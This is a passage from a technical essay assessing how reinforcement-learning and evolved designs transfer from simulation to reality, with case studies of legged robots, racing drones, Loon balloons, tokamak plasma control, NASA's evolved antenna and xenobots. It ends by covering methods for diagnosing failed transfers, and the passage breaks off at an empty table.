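Here $V$ is the voltage, $i$ the current, $\omega$ the motor's speed and $\tau$ its torque, or turning force. The other letters are constants of the motor. The current takes time to build up, so the torque lags behind the command. Once the current has settled, the torque is $k_t(V - k_e\omega)/R$, which falls as the motor turns faster. According to Bao and colleagues, policies trained without these effects are often too aggressive or badly timed for a real robot.

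Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, replaced the equations for the robot's motors with a small neural network. They recorded the four-legged robot ANYmal for less than four minutes while it moved its feet up and down at various speeds and people pushed it. The network learned to predict each joint's torque from that joint's recent speeds and position errors. On data from the trained walking policies, its average error was about 1 newton metre, compared with 5.7 for a model that assumes an ideal motor with instant response.

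The rest of the simulator was an ordinary physics engine with rigid parts and strict contact laws. Hwangbo and colleagues varied the robot's masses and dimensions during training, and training it to run took about four hours. The gait therefore came from a search within the physics engine, with the recordings used to make the simulated motors more accurate.

At a commanded speed of 1.6 metres per second, the trained policy ran at 1.58 in simulation and 1.5 on the ANYmal robot, whose previous record was 1.2. The gait resembled a trot with all four feet off the ground for part of each stride, but the airborne phases were longer than usual and uneven in length. Hwangbo and colleagues note that animals do not commonly move this way.

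They also trained one policy with an ideal motor model and another with a conventional model that they had tuned by hand for more than a week. On the robot, neither policy took a single step without falling. This is strong evidence that the learned motor model made the transfer possible. It doesn't show that the odd gait made the robot faster, since the old and new controllers differ in many other ways. Hwangbo and colleagues suspect that the gait is one of several that are nearly optimal. They could test this by training a policy to run with shorter airborne phases of equal length and racing it against the first. The published speed test is a single run over about ten metres, with no count of repeats.

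Their explanation of another result is easier to check. A separate policy, trained to follow speed commands, used 23–36% less torque than the older controller. Hwangbo and colleagues attribute this to its straighter knees, which were bent 10–15 degrees less. In a leg with two equal segments of length $\ell$, a force $F$ along the line from foot to hip puts a torque on the knee of

$$\tau_{\text{knee}} = F\,\ell\,\sin(\phi/2)$$

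where $\phi$ is the bend of the knee. If the old controller bent the knees by 40 degrees, straightening them to 28 would cut this torque by 29%. Posture could thus account for a saving of the right size. Running the learned policy with its knees bent as far as the old controller's would test the explanation on the robot.

ANYmal also learned to get up after a fall, which is difficult to plan by hand because so many parts of the body can touch the ground or each other. Training took 11 hours, and the first attempt on the robot worked. After the team relaxed a limit on joint speed, the robot got up from all nine random starting positions, including one almost upside down. Nine successes out of nine are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28%. But Hwangbo and colleagues knew of no earlier robot of similar size and complexity that could do this, so even a few successes were a new result.

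The policies kept working for more than three months, even after hardware changes added as much as 2 kg to the robot and a new joint drive had a spring three times as stiff as the old one. The learned motor model did not describe the new drive, but it was good enough to train policies that could tolerate its errors.

### Spot: fitting the motor limits

In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a running policy for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. They first trained a policy with default settings and ran it on the robot. They then adjusted eight numbers in the simulator until the simulation matched the recordings from the robot. Two were for joint friction, and six described how much torque the knees can produce at different speeds.

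Comparing the simulated and real robots moment by moment would have been misleading, because small errors add up and the two soon drift apart. Miller and colleagues therefore compared how often each joint angle, speed and command occurred. One of their measures is the Wasserstein distance, which for a single quantity is

$$W = \int \left|F_{\text{sim}}(x) - F_{\text{real}}(x)\right| dx$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of measurements below $x$. If every simulated knee angle is 2 degrees too large, the distance is 2 degrees.

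This avoids the drift but ignores the order of events. Two movements that pass through the same angles and speeds in a different order can get the same score, so a small distance doesn't prove that the robot performs the simulated manoeuvre. Miller and colleagues also plotted knee commands and torques over time, and these matched the simulation more closely after the fit.

A policy retrained in the adjusted simulator ran at 5.2 metres per second on an outdoor track. The policy trained before the adjustment reached 3.7, and Spot's standard controller reached 1.6. Gaits with an airborne phase failed on the robot before the adjustment and worked afterwards.

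The comparison with 3.7 is more informative than the headline tripling over the standard controller, because a commercial controller may have been designed for goals other than top speed. But the comparison with 3.7 doesn't isolate the effect of the motor limits, because the team also made small changes to the reward when they retrained. They credit the result to modelling friction, torque limits and sensor noise together, and don't report separate speed tests for each. Elsewhere in the paper they say that the noise was not necessary for good transfer. They also don't report how many speed runs they did.

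The simulator still had one error. It did not include the limits of Spot's power supply, and the real legs swung forward more slowly than the simulated ones. Spot reached 5.2 metres per second anyway, so its running speed alone would not have revealed the problem.

Training rewarded the policy for keeping the robot's feet in step with a desired gait, as well as for following speed commands, so the policy did not discover the gait entirely on its own. The trials mainly show that Spot's existing motors can move it much faster than its standard controller does.

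### Swift against human champions

In drone racing, pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through gates using video from an onboard camera. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced an autonomous drone called Swift against three human champions. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. The drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and the humans practised on the course for a week.

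Swift's policy trained in simulation for 50 minutes. The reward favoured moving towards the next gate, keeping the gate in view and steering smoothly, and it penalised crashes. The team then flew the policy around the real course for about 50 seconds while external cameras tracked the drone's exact position. They used the recordings to model errors in the drone's estimate of its own position and in its simulated acceleration. After further training with these corrections, Swift flew using only its onboard sensors.

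More real data went into the result than the 50 seconds. Kaufmann and colleagues had already fitted the simulator's aerodynamics to flights on the race track, and its battery and motor controller models to logs. The policy still learned its manoeuvres in simulation, without demonstrations of how to fly the course.

Swift won 5 of 9 races against the first champion, 4 of 7 against the second and 6 of 9 against the third, or 15 of 25 in all. A drone with an even chance in every race would do at least as well about 21% of the time, so the results show that Swift can compete with champions but are weak evidence that it is better. The lap times are stronger evidence. Over hundreds of practice and race laps, Swift was faster on average and more consistent, although the humans did not try for a fast time on every lap. It also set the fastest race time by half a second.

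In the split-S, a half-loop down through two stacked gates, the human pilots were faster than Swift at the beginning and end but slower overall. Swift turned more tightly. It also turned to face the next gate later than the humans did, relying in the meantime on other cues about its position.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift plans over a longer period than human pilots, who look about one gate ahead. But Swift also responds to what it senses in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots take 220 on average. At 20 metres per second, a drone covers 3.6 metres in the extra 180 milliseconds. A quicker pilot can start a turn later and correct it sooner, so the faster response might explain Swift's tighter line without any difference in planning. Flying Swift with an added delay of 180 milliseconds would help separate the two explanations, provided the policy was also trained with that delay.

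Kaufmann and colleagues used simulation to test what made the transfer possible. They compared Swift with a policy trained on simple physics, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller following a precomputed path. All four completed the course under ideal conditions. When the simulator used more accurate aerodynamics or realistic sensor errors, only Swift could finish a lap. This makes the corrections to Swift's simulator a likely cause of its success, but the team did not race a version trained without them on the real track.

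### Why learning beat optimal control

A conventional racing drone uses optimal control, which calculates good commands from a mathematical model of the vehicle. Usually one program plans a path and another follows it. Song, Romero and colleagues compared two such controllers with a learned policy in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023). One, trajectory tracking, is meant to keep the drone at each point of the planned path at a set time. The other, contouring control, follows the path but adjusts the timing during flight.

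All three used the same simple model of the drone for planning or training. Song and colleagues then tested them on that model, in a more realistic simulator, and on a physical drone whose position they measured with external cameras. These are the success rates and average lap times:

| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
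| Realistic simulator | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Physical drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

Trajectory tracking was fastest on the model it was built for but crashed immediately on the physical drone. Its plan uses all the available thrust, leaving none to correct errors. Earlier researchers had made it 100% reliable on a real drone by limiting the thrust, but its laps then took 6.12 seconds. The learned policy's advantage is best described as reliable flight at a speed where the alternatives crash. Song and colleagues do not state how many physical flights the percentages are based on.

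Reinforcement learning may have outperformed the conventional controller because it is better at maximising a given objective, or because it can use a better objective. To test the first explanation, the researchers trained a policy to follow the same planned path as the conventional controller. The policy followed the path less accurately than the controller did, so better optimisation was not the explanation.

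To test the second, they trained one policy to follow the path and another to make progress towards the next gate, both without randomisation. The reward for progress at step $k$ was

$$r_k = d_{k-1} - d_k - b\,\|\omega_k\|$$

where $d_k$ is the distance to the next gate and the last term is a small penalty for fast rotation. Added up over the approach to one gate, the distances cancel except for the first and the last. Every route to the gate then earns the same amount for progress, and the policy gains by arriving sooner and starting on the next gate. If a gust or a weak battery pushes the drone off course, it has no old path to return to.

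In the realistic simulator, the policy rewarded for progress passed every gate and the path-following policy failed. The test was careful because only the objective changed, but it took place entirely in simulation. The policies Song and colleagues flew in reality could also have benefited from randomised drag and thrust and a measured control delay. Flying the path-following policy on the physical drone would show how much of the advantage in real flight comes from the objective.

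*Race to Recovery* (2026), a paper on training driving systems through racing, calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach to controlling vehicles at their limits. It cites Swift and the earlier success in Gran Turismo. But Gran Turismo is a game, and Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with conventional controllers in simulation. The physical flights by Song and colleagues are more direct evidence for the claim.

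Song and colleagues also flew a more powerful drone, which could lift 12 times its own weight. It completed all 15 laps over five flights, reaching 108 km/h, even though an old battery lost much of its voltage in one flight. On another course, the learned policy beat three human champions in time trials. It took a shorter route and flew closer to the gates' edges. The researchers attribute this partly to the external cameras, which measured the drone's position almost perfectly. A human pilot, or a drone with only onboard sensors, might hit the gates on the same route.

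### Racing without external tracking

In April 2025 the organisers of a competition in Abu Dhabi banned external tracking. Every autonomous team used a drone supplied by the organisers, with one forward-facing camera and motion sensors. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, built at Delft University of Technology. The system completed two laps of an 11-gate course in 16.56 seconds and reached speeds of up to 100 km/h.

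The system also won a knockout tournament against human pilots, beating three world champions. None of the three recorded a finishing time in those races, and the Delft drone did not record one in the final either, so those races are little help in comparing speeds. A better comparison is with the fastest human time in the published results, 19.14 seconds in another heat, which was about 2.5 seconds slower than the Delft drone's 16.59 in the semi-final.

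Like OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand, the Delft policies learned in heavily randomised simulations. For most of the policies, the team varied most properties of the drone by 40% or more. They used real flight data to correct the estimate of the camera's angle, which could change after a crash. They flew a cautious policy around the course, then adjusted the estimated angle until the gates' positions in the images matched those expected from the drone's estimated position.

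Simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates predicted real ones less well because the simulator did not reproduce errors in estimating position from camera images. The most reliable policy completed 38 of 43 real flights, and Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of its mishaps to development or hardware problems. Even if those 43 flights were a fair sample, the policy's true success rate could be from about 75% to 96%.

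On the fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds differed substantially from those of the standard simulated drone, at times falling outside a 30% margin either way, yet the drone finished the lap. Bahnam and colleagues credit the heavy randomisation. That is plausible, but feedback could also have helped, and the policies they list also differ in their rewards, camera angles and simulated gate sizes. A direct test would train two policies that differ only in the amount of randomisation and fly them on the same course.

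Another team at the event used separate programs for planning and control. Its top speed in the main time trial was 43.2 km/h, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025). The drones and the course were the same, so the Delft system performed better as a whole. But the teams also estimated their drones' positions differently, and a drone with an uncertain position estimate has to fly slowly regardless of its controller. *On Your Own* (2025), a study of racing in halls without tracking equipment, lists both reliable position estimates at extreme speeds and better transfer from simulation as open problems. To compare the controllers alone, the teams would have to run both with the same cameras and position-estimation software.

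## Testing strategies for balloons, fusion plasmas, antennas and living tissue

Researchers who work with stratospheric balloons, fusion machines, satellites or living cells get far fewer trials than a drone team, which can fly the same course dozens of times and repair what breaks. They can seldom test separately whether a strategy produces the simulated movement, whether the simulated forces cause it, and whether it works for the supposed reason. They therefore have to rely more on the simulation, so it matters how well people understand the physics in it.

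### Loon's balloons

Loon, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. The balloons had no propellers and could steer only by rising or sinking, so a controller had to find a height where the wind blew in a useful direction. The controller's task, called station-keeping, was to keep the balloon within 50 km of a point on the ground.

In 2020 Marc Bellemare and colleagues at Google and Loon published a controller that had learned this task by reinforcement learning. Loon's own simulator was private, but Google later released a public one for the same problem, which Greaves and Castro (2022), in *The Balloon Learning Environment*, introduced. Its vertical physics is simple. According to Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, a rising balloon moves at the speed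 $\dot{h}$ at which air resistance balances its spare lift:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, C_d A\, \dot{h}^2 = (\rho V - m)\,g$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the air, $V$ the balloon's volume, $m$ its mass, $A$ its cross-section, $C_d$ its drag coefficient and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. The balloon sinks by pumping in air, which makes it heavier. It drifts sideways with the wind.

Wind is the main difficulty, because a balloon measures it only at its own position. The public simulator computes the true wind as $W = W_0 + b$, where $W_0$ is the forecast that the agent sees and $b$ is random noise. A neural network trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, generates the forecasts. Osprey explains in *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI* that Bellemare and colleagues also added noise to historical winds, because the data were too sparse to cover everything a balloon might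 encounter. This is domain randomisation applied to the simulator's largest known error, and a policy that relies entirely on the forecast will do badly in many trials.

Researchers who flew other balloons through the tropical stratosphere found that ERA5's winds were typically off by more than 3 metres per second, both east–west and north–south. An unexpected wind of that speed carries a balloon 50 km in under five hours. Random noise added to simulate these errors may also have the wrong pattern in space and time. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids choosing a noise formula by giving the agent ERA5 winds as its forecast and using separately generated winds to move the balloon.

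*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes a July 2019 test above Peru in which Loon flew one balloon with a learned controller and one with StationSeeker, the controller that the learned one was meant to replace. Candido was Loon's chief technology officer and had helped write StationSeeker. The learned controller kept its balloon consistently closer to the target. The two balloons flew near each other, which made the comparison fair, but there was only one pair.

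Loon then flew a later version, Perciatelli44, over the equatorial Pacific for 39 days. The balloons flew for nearly 3,000 hours in total, with an average of about three in the air at a time. Candido reports that the learned controller kept balloons in range more often than StationSeeker did and used less power.

A helpful wind pattern can last for days, so these 3,000 hours are not independent trials. Osprey adds that disturbances from higher latitudes reached the tropics during the flights and probably made station-keeping easier. He thinks the controller might do less well elsewhere. The same doubt applies equally to gliders trained to soar on rising air. The balloon flights are good evidence about the equatorial stratosphere in those weeks, but weaker evidence about other places and seasons.

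Perciatelli44 changed height to catch different winds, as balloonists have always done, but it used the manoeuvre differently from StationSeeker. StationSeeker headed straight for the target, often flew past it and had to turn back. Perciatelli44 approached the target less often and drifted inside the permitted area as passively as it could, which left power for larger manoeuvres when it drifted out. In the public simulator, agents also learned to sink in the afternoon. Sinking requires pumping air in, which takes electricity that the solar panels supply by day. A balloon that is low at dusk can still change height overnight without draining its battery, because letting air out to rise takes no electricity.

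To check whether patience explains the gain, Loon's engineers could have programmed StationSeeker to wait in the same way. Pasetsky and colleagues instead wrote a planner that uses the simulator's equations to plan the next 12 hours of flight and revises the plan every 72 minutes. In 10,000 simulated two-day flights, it kept the balloon in range 39.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Perciatelli44.

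The planner used the same balloon equations as the test, an advantage it would lose in the real stratosphere. But even its crudest version, which held the balloon's temperature, volume and battery charge fixed, beat Perciatelli44. Correcting the wind forecast with the balloon's own measurements mattered most. When Pasetsky and colleagues tripled the usual wind noise, the planner lost its lead, apparently because it relied too heavily on its wind estimates. Reinforcement learning had therefore found a better strategy than Loon's engineers had, though probably not the best one. Its strategy may also tolerate bad forecasts unusually well.

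### Plasma shapes in the TCV tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into charged particles. The plasma's shape affects how well it keeps its heat. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained policies to control that shape in TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, by setting the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

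Their simulator, FGE, treats the coils and the vessel's metal as electric circuits. It treats the plasma as always in balance, with the magnetic force equal to the outward push of the pressure:

$$\mathbf{J} \times \mathbf{B} = \nabla p$$

where $\mathbf{J}$ is the density of the electric current, $\mathbf{B}$ the magnetic field and $\nabla p$ the change in pressure from place to place. Physicists have good reason to trust this equation, but it doesn't determine how pressure and current are distributed inside the plasma. FGE leaves out the flow of heat and current that would settle this and uses simple curves with adjustable numbers instead.

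To deal with the simulator's errors, Degrave and colleagues varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile between training runs, within ranges taken from earlier experiments. They also added measured delays and sensor noise. When the plasma entered a state that they knew the simulator represented badly, they ended the run and gave the agent a large penalty so that it would learn to avoid such states. TCV's power supplies sometimes get stuck when the current in a coil changes direction. The researchers had not modelled this fault, so they used the reward to penalise currents near zero, and the policy learned to reverse the current with a higher voltage.

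Training usually took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel. The policies then ran on TCV without further training. The team thought a reasonable target for the first test was an error within 5 kiloamperes for the plasma current and 2 cm for the shape. Typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 cm.

The second figure depends on an indirect estimate of the plasma's edge. A program infers the edge after the experiment from magnetic readings, using the same balance equation as the simulator, and its result typically agrees with camera images to about 1 cm. If that error is independent of the policy's own, the two combine to about 1.25 cm, which is still within the target.

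The policies also produced more difficult shapes. One plasma was nearly twice as tall as it was wide, which holds heat better but makes the plasma vertically unstable. Degrave and colleagues calculated that a vertical displacement would grow at a rate of more than 1.4 kilohertz, so it would become about 2.7 times larger every 0.7 milliseconds. Without correction, a displacement of a thousandth of a millimetre would in theory grow to more than a metre in 10 milliseconds. A policy can't hold such a plasma by luck, even once, which partly makes up for the small number of experiments. But one success is little evidence of how often the same policy would succeed on another day. The researchers ran one experiment twice, first without extra heating and then with it, and the policy performed similarly in both runs until the heating began.

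The most unusual result was a pair of separate plasmas in the same vessel, called droplets. The policy held both for the full 200 milliseconds while increasing the current in each, and a camera image shows them side by side. For this training, the simulator treated the plasmas as having no pressure and used an older model of how their currents change. As with Spot's missing power limit, the policy's success on the machine did not mean that the simulator was right.

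The designers asked for two plasmas, so the agent did not discover the droplets, but they left the shapes to the policy as the currents rose. Degrave and colleagues concede that existing methods could probably have stabilised the droplets too, after a great deal of work, so the main gain was that designing a controller took less effort.

A better candidate for a discovery came when the reward specified only a steady position and current. The policy made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. Physicists already knew that tall plasmas are less stable, so this was a rediscovery, but it shows the policy using real physics that wasn't written into its reward. Some policies also used two groups of coils together that conventional controllers usually keep for separate jobs. That may be newer, though nobody tested whether it works better than keeping them separate.

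Later work on plasmas has addressed problems that involve more than shape. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, studied a disturbance in which magnetic field lines break and rejoin. FGE could not have been used for this because it assumes the plasma is in balance and identical all the way around the ring. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, returned to TCV to study the rampdown, in which operators safely shut down the plasma. Predicting first is valuable when experiments are scarce, because a team that has committed to a prediction can't adjust the model afterwards to fit the one result available.

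### NASA's evolved antenna

An antenna's shape determines how it sends out radio waves, so it needs no controller. A simulator can calculate these waves for almost any bent wire. Simulators typically divide the wire into short straight pieces and find the current in each by solving Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. They then add up the waves from all the pieces to find how strongly the antenna transmits in each direction.

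A group led from NASA's Ames Research Center used this kind of calculation to evolve an antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission of three satellites. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) presents an early design and a flight prototype. The group ran two evolutionary algorithms, one that evolved a branching set of instructions for building the antenna and another that evolved a list of numbers.

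They built the best antenna from each and measured both. The mission's contractor had designed by hand an antenna with four wires wound in a spiral, called a quadrifilar helix. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that both evolved antennas outperformed it.

The requirements changed during flight testing. A different launch vehicle would put the satellites into a much lower orbit, where the four-armed design no longer met the specification (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2005, *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna*). The group adjusted the score and ran the search again. They had a new design in less than a month, according to SpaceRef's *‘Borg’ Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna*. The satellites went into orbit on 22 March 2006 (NASA, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*).

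Measuring an antenna tests the simulation more directly than flying a balloon or running a tokamak, because the antenna is a bent wire with no controller to compensate for the simulation's errors. A balloon's controller can correct for a bad forecast, and a tokamak's can correct for a wrong plasma resistance. If the antenna's measured signal matches the calculated one in every direction, the simulator modeled the relevant physics correctly. Launch and orbit then test other things, such as whether the wire survives the vibration.

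The simulation can still be wrong. At 8 gigahertz, the low end of the X band (around 8 to 12 gigahertz), the wavelength is about 3.7 cm, so a bend that is 1 mm out of place is off by almost 3% of a wavelength, which can matter for a delicate design. The satellite's metal body also reflects waves. A search might also exploit errors in the numerical method, for example by placing wires so that they nearly touch, where approximations for thin wires become unreliable. Engineers can check for this by dividing the wire into smaller pieces and seeing whether the answer changes, just as they would shorten a physics engine's time step.

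Of the results from these four projects, the antenna has the clearest claim to be a new design. An evolutionary search produced its shape, and it met the mission's requirements better than an expert's design for the same job. But it revealed no new law of radio waves. The comparison also included only one hand-made design, so it doesn't show that evolutionary search beats antenna engineers in general.

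### Xenobots

In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) evolved bodies for small living machines called xenobots and built them from frog cells. Their simulator represents a body as a block of soft cubes. Some cubes are passive, like skin, and others contract and expand twice a second, like heart muscle. The researchers searched for arrangements of the two kinds of cube and scored each body by how far it moved in ten seconds.

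The first xenobot designs did not transfer from simulation to living tissue. The team had simulated them on dry land and let evolution tune the timing of every muscle cube. The winning designs bounded, with no part touching the ground for 47% of each stride. Real xenobots live in a dish of water and always kept part of their underside on the bottom. The builders also could not set the timing of individual heart cells.

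For the second round, Kriegman and colleagues reduced gravity to imitate buoyancy and added drag. They also gave each muscle cube a random timing, so a design had to move well because of its shape rather than perfectly timed contractions. This use of randomness is close to what Jakobi proposed for implementation aspects, and they cite his work. The new designs touched the ground for 93.3% of the test, compared with 52.7% in the first round.

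They then ran the search 100 times from different starting populations, took the best design from each run and filtered these designs in two steps:

1. They changed the timing of the muscle cubes at random again and ranked the designs by how well they kept moving.
2. Starting with the most robust, they rejected designs that they could not build or that left too little room for other tissue. Growing tissue closes small gaps, so any notch had to be at least 0.1 mm wide, about 12% of the body's length. No more than half of the body could be muscle.

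The builders shaped clumps of frog cells with fine forceps and a hot wire, and added heart tissue. They also changed the organisms to match the simulation. Frog skin normally grows cilia, tiny beating hairs that can move the whole body through water. The simulator had no cilia, so the builders injected embryos with genetic material that stopped cilia from growing, which left the heart muscle as the only source of movement.

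Researchers built six xenobots of one design and recorded 27 trials of ten minutes each. The direction in which the xenobots moved matched the simulation's prediction more closely than chance would explain. The researchers then turned the same six upside down for another 22 trials. The inverted design covered much less distance in simulation, and so did the inverted xenobots.

None of the other three projects tested the supposed cause this directly. An upside-down xenobot has the same cells and muscle and is in the same dish, so its weaker movement is good evidence that the arrangement of the body matters, but doesn't show which part of it does. Also, 49 trials on six bodies provide less information than trials on 49 separate bodies would.

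The agreement covers only the direction of travel and the effect of turning the body over, so a design can pass on both while moving at quite a different speed from its simulated version. The real xenobots also moved partly by different means from the simulated ones. Their heart cells spontaneously began to contract in step, an effect that the simulator left out and that Kriegman and colleagues say aided movement.

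Kriegman and colleagues describe the first-round designs as non-transferable and claim success for "at least one design" from the second round, but they don't say in the main article how many designs failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

The evidence for the other behaviours is uneven. Physical xenobots pushed loose particles into piles, and pairs of them collided and circled each other, as in simulation. Some simulated bodies evolved a hole that reduced drag, and a later search turned the hole into a pouch for carrying objects. The team built a physical body with such a hole but without muscle, so carrying an object in a pouch was shown only in simulation. The bodies were new and unlike anything in a frog, but they moved by pushing against a surface with a contracting muscle, which is a very old way to move.

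### How far to trust a simulation before the trial

The four simulators were uncertain about different things, and the physical evidence differed just as much:

| Project | Best-understood part | Main uncertainty | Physical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loon balloons | Lift and drag | Wind away from the balloon | One pair of balloons, then nearly 3,000 flight hours |
| TCV plasmas | Magnetic forces and circuits | Pressure and current inside the plasma | One or two reported experiments per shape |
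| ST5 antenna | Radiation from a wire | Construction and the satellite's body | Measured prototypes, then a mission |
| Xenobots | Basic mechanics of soft bodies | Muscle timing, tissue and contact with the dish | 49 trials of one design |

Simulated results for evolved antennas were good evidence even before anyone had built one, because engineers have tested Maxwell's equations on wires and metal surfaces for more than a century, and the equations don't change when a wire has an unfamiliar shape. The xenobot simulator, by contrast, uses soft cubes as a rough stand-in for tissue. Even if engineers had tuned the cubes to match ten bodies, they would have little reason to expect a good match for an eleventh that looked nothing like the others, and a search tends to produce unusual bodies.

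The effect of search on scores widens this difference. Among the 1,000 walking controllers, the winner kept only a fifth of its lead when the simulator's errors were twice as large as the real differences between controllers. If an antenna simulator's errors were a tenth as large as the real differences between designs, the winner would keep 99% by the same formula. The bounding xenobots suggest that even a fifth can be optimistic for tissue, because their simulator wrongly assumed dry land and perfect timing, and the search could exploit both errors.

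A simulator needs accurate input values as well as good equations. Physicists understand the motion of air well, yet the Loon team could not predict the wind a few kilometres above a balloon, because too few instruments measure it. More wind measurements would have helped Perciatelli44 more than further research into fluid mechanics. Similarly, the magnetic forces in the tokamak were well understood, but researchers had to take the plasma's internal pressure from earlier experiments.

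A weak theory can also be good enough if the strategy doesn't depend on its weak part. Nobody could predict when each heart cell would contract, so Kriegman and colleagues looked for bodies that moved whatever the timing. The xenobots' direction of travel then depended mostly on their shape, which the simulator represented much better. An investigator with money for only a few trials should use them to test the part of the theory that the strategy depends on. This may mean measuring one carefully made prototype of an antenna, but for a xenobot it means building several bodies, including some that should fail according to the simulation.

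## Working out why a transfer failed

Suppose the engineer finally runs the vibrating gait on the built leg, and it hops only 15 cm instead of the simulated 40. It is tempting to write the gait off as an exploit, but there are at least three possible explanations:

- The strategy's premise is false. The gait assumes that the spring keeps most of its energy during the flight, and the real spring may lose it.
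- The leg executes the strategy badly. At 100 radians per second, one vibration takes 63 milliseconds. If the motor starts the vibration 16 milliseconds late, the leg lands a quarter of a cycle out of step, with the spring at its natural length instead of compressed.
- The trial took place outside the conditions the engineer simulated, for example on a rubber mat when every simulated floor was hard.

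A failed transfer is evidence against the strategy only if the strategy's premise is false. If the motor responds late, the remedy is a faster motor or an earlier command, and if the floor is too soft, the remedy is a narrower claim. Recording the spring's length would help to tell damping from delay, because heavy damping makes the vibration die away by landing, while a late motor leaves it strong but out of step.

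### Replaying the trial in the simulator

Aljalbout and colleagues describe a way to compare a real trial with the simulator, called offline replay error. The engineer records the robot's actions and movements, then feeds the same actions into the simulator without letting the policy react. The error is

$$E_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}}\right\|^2$$

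where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $T$ the number of steps. A large value shows that the simulator represents this trial badly, but not why. Small errors also grow, so most of the total may come from late in the trial, long after whatever caused it.

It is therefore more useful to look for the first moment when the two recordings differ by more than sensor noise. If the motor angles diverge before take-off, the most likely cause is an error in the motor model. If everything matches until the leg is in the air and then only the real spring slows down, the engineer should suspect damping. A difference that begins at touchdown suggests an error in the contact model.

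A second replay can show whether the error is in the motor model or in the rest of the simulated leg. This time the engineer feeds in the forces the real motor produced, instead of the commands it received. If the simulation now matches the real leg, the equations for the body are good enough and the motor model is wrong.

Neither replay tests the sensors, because the policy isn't choosing the actions. To test them, the engineer can place the simulated robot in each recorded position, calculate what its sensors would read, and compare the results with the real readings. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of a robot hand, likewise treats perception, motors and contact as separate sources of error. A hand might drop an object because its estimate of the object's position was wrong, it pressed with the wrong force, or the surface was more slippery than in training.

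Aljalbout and colleagues also list symptoms that different errors tend to produce. Here are some of them, each with a simple check:

| Symptom on the robot | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Jerky or late movement, especially at speed | Motors respond more slowly than simulated ones | Commanded and measured joint angles |
| Too little force in fast movements | Battery voltage drops under load | The same trial with a fresh battery |
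| Movements overshoot or fall short | Wrong mass, friction or other value | Direct measurements |
| Objects slip from the robot's grip | Simplified contact model | Contact forces and surface friction |
| Performance changes over time | Wear or heat | A repeat of an earlier trial |
| Freezing or slowing down | Late or lost messages | Times at which commands arrive |

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the table helps an engineer decide where to look first but can't replace the replay.

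Replay works less well when something in the environment reacts to the robot. *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026) describes policies trained against models of fish behaviour and tested on a robot with live guppies. Even the best model left a significant gap, which fitting recorded paths alone would hardly have revealed. One major difference was that real fish behaved more variably than simulated ones.

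### Correcting the fault and training again

Once the engineer has found a likely fault, the next steps are:

1. Correct that part of the simulator and leave the rest alone.
2. Run the saved policy in the corrected simulator. It should now fail in the same way as on the robot. If it still succeeds, the correction has not explained the failure.
3. Train again, several times from different random starting points.
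4. Run the new policies on the robot.

If the strategy no longer appears after retraining, it was probably an exploit, like the bounding of the first xenobots, which largely disappeared once the researchers simulated water and unpredictable muscle timing.

If a policy trained in the corrected simulator finds the same strategy and it now works on the robot, the first policy had executed it badly. This happened with Spot's airborne gaits, which worked on the robot only after the team had corrected the simulated joints. A team that had tried ANYmal only with policies trained on an idealised motor model might have concluded that learned running does not transfer.

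Both rules have exceptions. A sound strategy may fail to return because the new search missed it, so it helps to start some training runs from the old policy. A strategy may also return in simulation but fail on the robot again because the simulator has a second fault. The engineer can then repeat the procedure, but each correction risks fitting the simulator to the quirks of a few trials. It is safer to keep some recordings out of the fitting and use them only to test the corrected simulator.

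### Too little noise and too much

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey deliberately varied one possible cause of transfer failure, the amount of noise in the simulator. They simulated the Khepera robot using measurements of its motors and sensors, then evolved controllers with no noise, the measured amount, and double that amount. At each level, they did five runs in which the robot had to avoid obstacles and five in which it had to approach a lamp.

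They ran the evolved controllers on the real robot and scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation, out of 10. These are the averages:

| Simulated noise | Avoiding obstacles | Approaching the lamp |
|---|---|---|
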